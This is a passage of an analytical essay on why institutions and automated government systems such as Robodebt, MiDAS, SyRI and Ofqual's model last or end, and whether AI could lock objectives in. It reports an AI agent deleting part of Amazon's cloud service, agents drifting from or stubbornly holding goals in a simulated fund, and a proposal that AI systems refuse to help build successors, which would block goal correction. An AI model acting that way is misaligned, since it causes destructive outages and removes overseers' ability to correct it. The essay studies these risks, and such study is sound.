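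Institutions can resist reinterpretation by establishing categories that many other laws use. Since 1949 West German and then German law has distinguished legitimate politics from activities that threaten the democratic order. The distinction appears in rules on political parties, associations, free speech and public employment. Anyone who wants to change it has to challenge all these rules, and judges or officials who depart from it risk their reputations. In the 1970s critics in Germany and abroad attacked the political vetting of civil servants, but the main parties supported it and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1975.

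Institutions can also give their defenders control over the timing of reform. In the mid-1990s, when the Dutch press was paying unusual attention to the rights of small shareholders, the government proposed to reduce large shareholders' protection. It then spent two years negotiating with managers' associations and reached a compromise close to what they wanted. By then public interest had faded, and business lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law. Freitas-Groff also uses fading attention to explain why referendum results last, but in the Dutch case the defenders benefited from delay while the issue was still being negotiated.

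Defenders of the theory can answer that it already accounts for institutions' power, since vetoes and limits on discretion are features of institutions. Mahoney and Thelen also argue that many people make the best of existing rules instead of risking a fight to change them, which makes the status quo easier to defend. They credit this point to Capoccia himself.

Blocking a reform does not always preserve an institution. If managers keep a rule unchanged while the economy around it changes, the rule's effects may drift. Even Germany's test for banning political parties has changed. In 1956 the Constitutional Court held that it could ban a party that had no prospect of achieving its aims. In 2017 it abandoned that position and refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party, which it considered too weak to succeed. The constitution still allowed bans, but the court had made them harder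 to obtain.

This defence could explain too much. If a new rule counts as layering or displacement, and an old rule in a changed world counts as drift, almost any history will fit the theory. Capoccia similarly complains that the theory leaves no room for an institution that keeps its rules and continues to shape behaviour in the same way. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify beforehand which effects should stay the same if the institution is stable. Capoccia wants to keep the theory and extend it in this direction. His cases show that incumbents can hold off change for years or decades, but not how often they succeed.

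### The same history as persistence and as change

Germany's training system has kept its form since 1897, with firms training workers under collective supervision, but it no longer serves its original political function of winning over conservative craftsmen. A historian who defined its function more broadly, as teaching young workers a trade to a common standard, would say that the function had persisted too.

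A list of abolitions would show the House of Lords as continuous since 1660, when it returned after an 11-year gap. But its power to block almost any law ended in 1911. Measures of how long institutions last, such as Lewis's for government agencies, can therefore miss large changes if the name and organisation stay the same.

An institution's form may also survive because its function changes. Thelen, whom Mahoney quotes, argued that formal institutions do not last for long periods "by standing still". Germany's unions had no reason to defend the training system until it served their members.

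### Telling gradual change from a long-prepared break

When an institution ends suddenly, its official end may only confirm that people had already been behaving differently for years. Researchers could look for earlier changes in records of everyday decisions, such as how many fines inspectors imposed or which claims an office paid. American nuclear policy partly fits this pattern, because regulation tightened several years before Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission.

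A self-undermining institution would leave different evidence. People would still follow its rules until shortly before the end, so their everyday decisions would hardly change. The change would instead appear in whatever supported the institution, such as the balance between Genoa's clans. If neither everyday behaviour nor these supports had been changing, a large shock probably ended an otherwise secure institution.

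Researchers can also compare similar shocks at different times. If an institution easily survived a recession in one decade and collapsed in a milder one 20 years later, it had probably weakened in between. But no two shocks are identical, and a researcher who already knows when the institution ended may notice only the trends that fit that outcome.

Testing a prediction avoids this problem. In 2004 Greif and Laitin predicted that nationality would gradually matter less in Estonian politics as young Russian-speakers assimilated, while tribal divisions in Nigeria would remain strong. Researchers could now check both predictions against two decades of elections and surveys.

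## How long automated decision systems in government have lasted and what ended them

Officials often switch off an automated decision system but keep pursuing the goal built into it. The opposite happened to the House of Lords, which kept its name after it lost its veto. Automated decision systems are the closest existing cases to an objective built into an AI system, because humans remained formally in charge of them. Most were simple rules or statistical models, far less capable than the AI systems of 2026.

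### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples, and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 cases. Governments stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that appeared to come before any use, many of them on facial recognition.

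The table shows what contributed to the decisions. A single system can appear in several rows.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
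| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor in ending automated systems, but ending one already in use usually required outside pressure. Of the 31 systems that had been in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

The study cannot show how long automated systems usually last, because it includes only those that ended. Suppose these governments had run 200 similar systems for an average of five years each. The 31 endings would then imply a hazard of 3.1% a year, not far below the rate for Lewis's agencies. If they had run 2,000 systems for the same average time, the hazard would be 0.31%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, since most government bodies do not publish a list of the systems they use.

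The lifespans of the cancelled systems are misleading for the same reason. Redden and colleagues' detailed case studies give start and end years for 12 systems or groups of systems, and the median time between the two is four years. But all except one began in 2011 or later, so they could hardly have lasted more than a decade by the time of the study. Some of the 12 also never got beyond planning.

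Public registers could supply the missing information. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York had created them by the time the study appeared, and Britain had launched a transparency standard in November 2021. To be useful for measuring lifespans, a register would have to keep its entries for retired systems and record when each system started and stopped.

### Four systems and the warnings about them

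The Australian government created Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. Its software compared the income recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as a full year.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads her income over the year's 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights when she was claiming. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

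Government lawyers pointed out this conflict in late 2014, before the scheme began, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 the press was full of stories about people with false debts.

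The scheme lasted almost three more years, partly because the department corrected individual cases without changing the rule. When tribunal members decided in a person's case that averaging could not prove a debt, officials recalculated that person's debt and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. When a recipient sued in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. It stopped relying on averaging alone only after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt, shortly before it formally settled a second lawsuit.

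Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reported that state officials had designed it to run without human intervention. The system accused people of fraud and calculated their penalties. According to Government Technology, officials stopped using it without human checks in August 2015, more than a year after agency records show they should have known about a data problem. A press report in the AI Incident Database dates that change to shortly before a highly critical report by the state's auditor general.

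The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and reversed 85% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Until then, the state could profit from false accusations as well as true ones. The agency fund that received the fines had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million.

The Dutch government used SyRI to find people worth investigating for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from different public bodies on subjects such as work, housing and property. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the government described the method as a "simple decision tree" but refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check this description. They ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because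 the system's use was not transparent or verifiable enough.

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without exams. The education secretary directed it to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years'. Ofqual's model relied heavily on teachers' rankings of their students and each school's past results. The Royal Statistical Society wrote to Ofqual on 9 April to offer help and outline statistical problems that any such model would face. The society said publicly that important issues remained unresolved (Royal Statistical Society (2020), *RSS alerts Ofqual to stats issues relating to 2020 exam grading*). It and Ofqual could not agree on confidentiality terms, according to a letter from the chair of Parliament's education committee to the education secretary (Halfon (2020), in *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*).

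Ofqual's final grading model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Ofqual withdrew the model within days of publishing the A-level results.

| System | Objective built in | Period of operation | First credible warning | What forced the end | Time from warning to end |
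|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recover welfare overpayments | July 2015 to November 2019 | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's advice | About 5 years |
| MiDAS, without human checks | Detect and penalise benefit fraud | October 2013 to August 2015 | Internal records, by August 2014 | Probably the state audit | At least 1 year |
| SyRI | Identify likely fraud | January 2014 to February 2020 | Lawsuit, March 2018 | Court ruling | 22 months |
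| Exam grading | Keep grades in line with earlier years | March to August 2020 | Royal Statistical Society, April 2020 | Public protest | About 4 months |

### Why the delays differed

The delay between the first warning and a system's end depends on which warning counts as the first. For Robodebt, it falls to just under three years when counted from the press reports of December 2016. For SyRI, it rises to more than nine years if criticism of an earlier project is included. That project used benefit claimants' water consumption to check their living arrangements. After the Dutch data protection authority objected, officials moved the record-linking into a closed environment called the "black box", which they ran until 2010.

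Choosing cases that ended also distorts the delays in both directions. Experts criticise many projects that turn out well, so a warning looks more credible after a system has failed. But some governments are probably still running systems that experts have rightly criticised, and leaving those out makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

The exam model probably ended fastest because it affected so many people at once. Students received their A-level results on the same day, each had an alternative grade from a teacher, and their university places were at stake within weeks. Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who often could not tell how the department had calculated their debts. Many were poor, and each had to challenge a debt individually.

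In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor said that 89% of respondents to the regulator's consultation had agreed with the aims of its statistical approach, but that students would not accept lower grades based on rankings and predictions. He doubted that a better algorithm would have changed this. If he was right, earlier statistical advice might have improved the grades without saving the system.

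### Ending the software without ending the objective

In Australia, the change in November 2019 stopped officials from raising debts solely from averaged income, but they could still pursue overpayments. In its recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) assumed that debt recovery would continue and referred to data exchanges still operating between the welfare agency and the tax office. Rather than an end to automation, the commission wanted a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

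The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package that relied mostly on the scheme. Instead, it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts.

The Michigan agency kept its MiDAS software but required trained staff to make every fraud decision, and Michigan Public (2016) reported that the legislature had approved a bill to put the change into law. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later state audit found that the agency had undercalculated penalties in at least 49.4% of cases and might have missed $840 million. The agency still relied heavily on MiDAS and planned to replace it the following year. It kept its goal of punishing fraud after the automatic decisions and the scandal they caused had ended.

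The Hague court accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently important purpose and objected only to the means. Dutch intervention teams could also fight fraud without the SyRI software. Only 22 of the 160 projects they carried out between 2008 and 2014 used SyRI or its precursors. Losing it therefore gave them little reason to abandon the goal, although these figures don't cover the period after the ruling.

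England temporarily gave up its objective of holding grades to the earlier standard. Students received the grades their teachers had proposed, or the model's grade if it was higher, and results rose sharply. But in *Exams and assessments 2022 fairness and clarity* (2021), Ofqual, the regulator, announced that it would bring grades halfway back to the 2019 standard in 2022 and fully back in 2023. In *Exams head back to normality in 2023* (2022), the government confirmed the second step, which pursued the same goal through ordinary exams and grade boundaries.

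In all four cases, the narrow measure was easier to end than the broader goal. Australia stopped treating averaged income as proof of a debt, and England stopped using schools' past results to predict individual grades. Governments could return to earlier methods because the goals of recovering overpayments and keeping grades comparable were older than the software. An agency that had never pursued its goal by hand might find it harder to separate the goal from the measure.

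### Withdrawals of newer AI systems

Facial recognition, which relies on machine learning, is the main exception to the simple methods in these cases. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned its use, and found that police in New Zealand had decided not to adopt Clearview AI's system. In 2020, after Canada's privacy authorities began a joint investigation, Clearview told them it would stop offering its service in Canada. Many of these decisions came before any confirmed use, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to remove an established system.

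Dependence on a supplier can also end a newer system quickly. Los Angeles's school district launched an AI chatbot called Ed in March 2024 and switched it off about three months later, after the company that built it ran into financial trouble. A district that writes and runs its own software does not face this risk but may find the software harder to replace.

### A tax system from the 1960s

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used one such system, the Individual Master File, for about 60 years. It stores taxpayers' accounts, records their returns and payments, and produces the data for refunds and notices. According to an IRS (2026) privacy assessment approved in May, the system still updates accounts in nightly batches and uses no AI.

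The IRS has repeatedly failed to replace its 1960s-era tax system. It abandoned its first replacement project in 2009, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. It later set a 2030 target, but then suspended two essential parts of the work and reassigned the staff, which left the completion date unknown (GAO's *Information Technology*). By May 2024 it was testing a new processing engine that it hoped to use in the next tax season (Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says*, 2024). It then postponed the switch until after the 2025 season, a delay that could cost up to $70 million (Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024). The 2026 assessment lists the intended successor, CADE 2, among the systems that still read the old system's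 files.

The Master File is hard to replace partly because it contains about 200,000 lines of assembly code, a low-level programming language. Programmers have struggled for decades to reproduce its logic in a modern language (Federal News Network). Unlike an office routine, software can keep running when few people still know how it works.

The Master File is also hard to replace because so much depends on it. It exchanges data with more than two dozen other systems and agencies. Over 60,000 IRS employees use a system daily that draws on the agency's master files, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. These are the set-up and coordination costs that Arthur and North described, and they give the IRS a strong reason to keep the old system for another tax season.

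High switching costs are one reason the Master File has outlasted Robodebt. Another is that its main task is keeping accounts, which any tax authority has to do, and its basic purpose has not faced a legal challenge. Robodebt was used to accuse people, who could contest the accusations in court. A fairer test of whether switching costs protect a harmful objective would be a fraud-detection system that many other agencies relied on before anyone discovered its errors.

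Replacing an old system can also create new errors. MiDAS replaced a mainframe that was about 30 years old, and Michigan officials would neither confirm nor deny that the false accusations began with a problem in transferring the mainframe's data.

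## Whether AI would make institutional objectives last longer

Governments ended Robodebt and similar systems because people could still sue, protest or vote against them. Some researchers think much more capable AI could take away most of these options. History is only indirect evidence about their claim, because every institution studied has depended on people who aged, disagreed and could refuse orders.

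### The argument for lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Such persistence would be an extreme case of lock-in, a sharp and lasting narrowing of the outcomes that remain likely.

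Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want something else. Even loyal successors have to guess what the founders would have wanted in situations nobody foresaw, because a written constitution preserves only a little of its drafters' thinking. With AGI, an institution could store a system that had studied the founders' wishes in detail and consult it about each new dilemma.

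The stored system would have to keep the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping identical copies in many places, so no local disaster could destroy them all, and using error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. The institution could regularly reset its working systems to a tested state. A system that had to learn on the job might change, so less experienced copies could check its decisions. Several copies could also vote on important questions. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of having drifted from the original goal, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about 0.03%.

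Voting protects only against independent errors. Copies of one system share its flaws, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, if necessary by halting philosophy or even technological progress. Drift can also be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to new facts. A copy of the original system must learn about the past century before it can judge that century's problems, and what it learns makes it somewhat different from the original.

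The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another Forethought paper. He imagines a dominant government that has an AGI enforce a constitution, and reloads the original AGI to check that later versions have kept its goal. He compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

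### MacAskill's reply to the objection from history

MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into a lasting state even though it has always been in flux. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always comes to rest in one slot.

These comparisons show that a changing system can settle, but not that society will. A roulette ball stops because friction slows it, so MacAskill needs reasons to think that the causes of social change are weakening too. He suggests that people may live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. A single world power, or defences too strong for any attacker, could end conquest. Society may also discover every important technology, after which no invention could upset the existing order.

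It is unclear how much each of these causes has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

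MacAskill also argues that rulers would not need permanent control at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, then 40, and so on. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take just over 10,000 years. This requires the yearly hazard to halve at each stage, because each stage is twice as long as the one before but no riskier. The average hazard in a group of institutions can fall just because the fragile ones disappear, but MacAskill's argument requires a single government to become safer.

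### The two assumptions behind lock-in

The argument assumes that AI can reliably hold a goal. Finnveden and colleagues think researchers could probably achieve this with enough time and effort, but they are less sure of it than of the claims about storing information and resisting attack. The argument also assumes that some power is strong enough to suppress every rival. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

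The economist Robin Hanson challenged both assumptions in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep altering it, and it "rots" as it becomes harder to maintain. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, a podcast interview, he says people usually end up throwing such systems away. Finnveden and colleagues could reply that the owners of ordinary software rarely try to keep its purpose fixed, and have never had copies of an AGI to help them. That is a fair reply, but it still leaves no existing software that shows the stability they have in mind.

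On the second assumption, Hanson argued that immortal beings might go on competing. A reader of MacAskill's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, similarly asked whether several lasting AI institutions with conflicting values would evolve by natural selection. MacAskill's paper partly answers this, since rivals who could not conquer each other might each keep their own values. Hanson thought that one power could take over only if one AI suddenly became far more capable than everything else, which he considered unlikely. He was more worried that global bodies set up to restrain competition, including the kind MacAskill favoured, could themselves fix values in place.

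Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and arm it, so their argument doesn't rely on a sudden takeover. The institution could then, at the extreme, assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Finnveden and colleagues expect that price to fall steeply and think much less surveillance would be enough. Getting rival governments to hand over their armies looks harder than paying for the chips.

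Neither assumption holds for the AI that governments use today. A benefits office's fraud score may be a flawed proxy, but managers can change it, and courts and voters can force them to, so the practical question is whether the score will last five years or 50.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could affect an institution's ability to change its goals. An expensive system may work well for its original purpose but be hard to redirect, so the institution keeps that purpose to avoid paying for a replacement. AI can also reveal options that managers had missed, or warn them of a problem early enough to change course. The overall effect depends on what has usually ended institutions and how AI affects each of those causes.

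### How AI could affect each cause of ending

**Political turnover.** New governments often close agencies that their opponents created. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, elections could continue but matter less, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The paper compares such governments to states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

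But the same change could make it easier for a new government to reverse an old objective. Kulveit and colleagues also note that AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't build up independent power or defy orders out of conviction, as human officials sometimes do. A new minister could change the instructions in every office in a day. As long as elections decide who gives the instructions, AI may make a change of government more likely to end old objectives.

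The second Trump administration has tried to use AI to repeal rules it inherited. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* describes an internal presentation that claimed the government could eliminate half of all federal regulations. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a guide for reviewers at the US housing department, describes the tool as focused on deletions. Reviewers entered their changes in a spreadsheet, and the tool transferred them to draft legal notices. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that the administration had erased only a handful of major rules in more than a year. AI can find a rule and help draft its repeal, but the repeal still has to go through the legal process and may end up in court.

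**Renewed attention.** Many policies last because people stop thinking about them, and AI makes it much easier to review them. San Francisco's laws and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*). Checking them by hand for outdated provisions is slow and expensive, so the city worked with Stanford researchers who had built an AI tool to do it. The researchers later scanned 500 million words of state law, and New York's governor responded by ordering agencies to remove outdated requirements (Stanford HAI, *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*).

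These projects looked mainly for things like obsolete reports and commissions, which have few defenders. A harmful objective that somebody benefits from would be harder to remove, even after it was found. Automation can also reduce scrutiny, because managers have little reason to examine a system that clears its cases on time, and fewer clerks are present to notice when its results look wrong.

**Outside shocks.** Backup copies protect a system against fires and the loss of key staff, but they help less in a war or recession, which usually threatens an institution's budget or political support. AI also causes shocks. Chin and colleagues describe an AI agent that accidentally deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. An outage of that length would rarely end an institution, but its managers might lose confidence in the system.

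**Gradual reinterpretation.** AI probably makes it harder for staff to reinterpret an institution's objectives. German unions could turn a training system to their own purposes because people ran it and could be persuaded to run it differently. An automated fraud score leaves a clerk much less room to do this. But the effects of a fixed rule can still drift. A score built when most claimants had one employer might wrongly flag people who now have three, so the system would become worse at achieving its stated objective even though that objective hadn't changed.

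**Generational change.** When staff retire, an office loses their memory of how it worked before it had the AI system. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during bowel examinations became worse at finding growths. If officials lose their skills in the same way, the office will find it harder to return to manual work, though it may still manage to. The payments company Klarna cut staff in favour of AI, then decided it had gone too far and began hiring again.

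AI might also slow the change in beliefs that each new generation usually brings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to users and then learn from what those users write. The study found sudden and sustained falls in diversity after the release of new GPT models. These falls are consistent with such a loop, but the new models might also have attracted different users or questions.

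*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) goes much further. In its simulation, people lose the ability to challenge AI-run government within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. But the model assumes the feedback loops that produce this decline, so the result is not evidence that they exist.

AI seems most likely to weaken reinterpretation by staff and some effects of generational change. It could make turnover and renewed attention more powerful while elections and courts still work, but much less powerful if elections and courts stop working.

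### Why replacing models could shorten an objective's life

Companies replace AI models far more often than governments replace their civil servants. Each replacement gives managers a reason to ask what the system is for, because they need a standard to test the new model against. A replacement can also change an institution's work without anyone there deciding to change it. Chin and colleagues cite an AI director at the chipmaker AMD who complained that her team needed 80 times as many requests to get worse results after an update to Anthropic's Claude in February 2026.

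Whether an objective survives a change of model depends partly on what the new model receives from the old one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated hedge fund. They told AI agents to maximise profits, then sent them news and messages urging them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, while models from 2025 stuck to theirs almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and were shown its record, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests.

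In another test, the researchers changed the goal from profits to emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although a version of the same Claude model that reasoned before acting usually switched. At an agency, a new model might copy the old one's mistakes from its case files, or continue a policy that the agency had officially dropped. These were short simulations with models that companies have since replaced, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are now.

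Someone who wanted an objective to last could try to pass it on deliberately. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee the behaviour of its AI systems to other countries. One option is for each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. According to the paper, this would probably be harder than controlling a single system. It would also suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which they may need to correct its mistakes.

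Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, agrees that early technical choices can leave lasting marks on later models, which he calls "foundational imprints". But he mainly argues that writers such as Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that weakens human influence while saying little about resistance, such as strikes, protest movements or governments that choose a different path. He points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers, and that Hollywood's writers have already bargained for limits on the use of AI. He also accepts that the direct impact of the English machine-breakers of the early 19th century was often short-lived, so resistance may be likely but unsuccessful.

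Opponents will also have AI. A welfare recipient who could not tell how Robodebt had calculated her debt might now ask an AI model to check the figures and draft an appeal. Thousands of such appeals could make a faulty system too expensive to defend. The agency might respond by automating its replies, and then neither side would gain much.

Even supporters of the lock-in argument expect more upheaval at first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI would speed up technological progress, shifts in power and wars, so a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. They think this would give leaders a strong reason to invest in stability. The faster pace would also give leaders less time to achieve it.

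### What a lower hazard would do to lifespans

The size of these effects is unknown, but simple arithmetic shows how much they could matter. Suppose an objective has a yearly hazard of 3.65%, close to the rate for Lewis's agencies, and AI removes causes that make up two thirds of it. The two thirds is an assumption chosen for illustration, and no study has measured it. The remaining hazard is 3.65% / 3, or 1.22%, and the median life rises from 19 years to

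0.693 / 0.0122 = 57 years

The last two rows of the table add the opposing effects, which are also assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly hazard | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.65% | 19 years | 2.6% |
| AI removes two thirds of the hazard | 1.22% | 57 years | 30% |
| The same, but faster change doubles the remaining hazard | 2.43% | 28 years | 9% |
| AI removes two thirds, but managers replace the model every two years, with a 5% chance of dropping the objective each time | 3.78% | 18 years | 2.3% |

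A 5% chance of dropping the objective at each replacement is enough to cancel the whole gain. Whether AI lengthens or shortens an objective's life could therefore depend on whether managers review the objective when they buy a new model or just copy the old instructions across.

The calculation treats the causes as independent, which they may not be. Renewed attention and a change of government, for example, often lead to each other, so if AI weakened one of these causes, it might weaken the other.

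Lock-in would require a far larger reduction in the hazard. AI would have to remove 98% of the original hazard to raise the median life to 1,000 years, and 99.998% to raise it to a million years. A cause too rare to appear in any historical record could be enough to keep the median below a million years. If AI tripled the life of a government programme, that would therefore be very weak evidence that it could preserve a goal for a million years.

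### Which historical institutions are the closest comparison

The choice of comparison affects the hazard more than the assumed two thirds does. Using Freitas-Groff's state policies instead of Lewis's agencies lowers the hazard about nineteenfold, while the assumption in the illustration lowers it threefold.

| Historical group | How long it lasted | What it has in common with an AI-embedded objective | Main difference |
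|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision systems in government | Unknown, because researchers listed only those that ended | Software pursues a goal while humans remain in charge | Most were much simpler than current AI |
| US federal agencies | Half ended within about 18 years | They pursue a goal through established procedures, and new governments can close them | The goal often moves to another agency |
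| State policies decided by close votes | Nearly 80% were in force after a century | They stay in place until somebody acts | People carry them out and can soften their effects |
| Written constitutions | Half ended within 18 years | Their authors try to bind their successors | No outside authority enforces them |

Automated government systems are the closest match for today's case, but we lack figures for how long they last. Agencies are probably the best guide to how long a particular measure, such as a fraud score, will last, because agencies and measures are both ways of carrying out a goal, and managers can replace either without giving up the goal. State policies are a better guide to how long the goal itself will last, which usually survived when governments shut down automated systems.

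The distant case has no good comparison. A constitution has a similar purpose to MacAskill's scheme, but lacks the enforcer that is supposed to make the scheme work. Oil-funded states show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less, although they still need human soldiers and officials. Japan nearly eliminated guns while it was isolated, which is a small example of a power without rivals. As Finnveden and colleagues recount, it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. No such fleet could exist in their scenario, so the case shows why they need to assume a single dominant power but can't show what would happen under one.

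All these institutions also relied on people to carry out their rules. No earlier government could copy its best official a million times, return her to how she was on her first day, or ask that earlier version to judge her later decisions. Large groups of AI systems may behave in ways that no group of people has. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns against assuming that they will act like humans, and treats social science as only a starting point for designing institutions for them.
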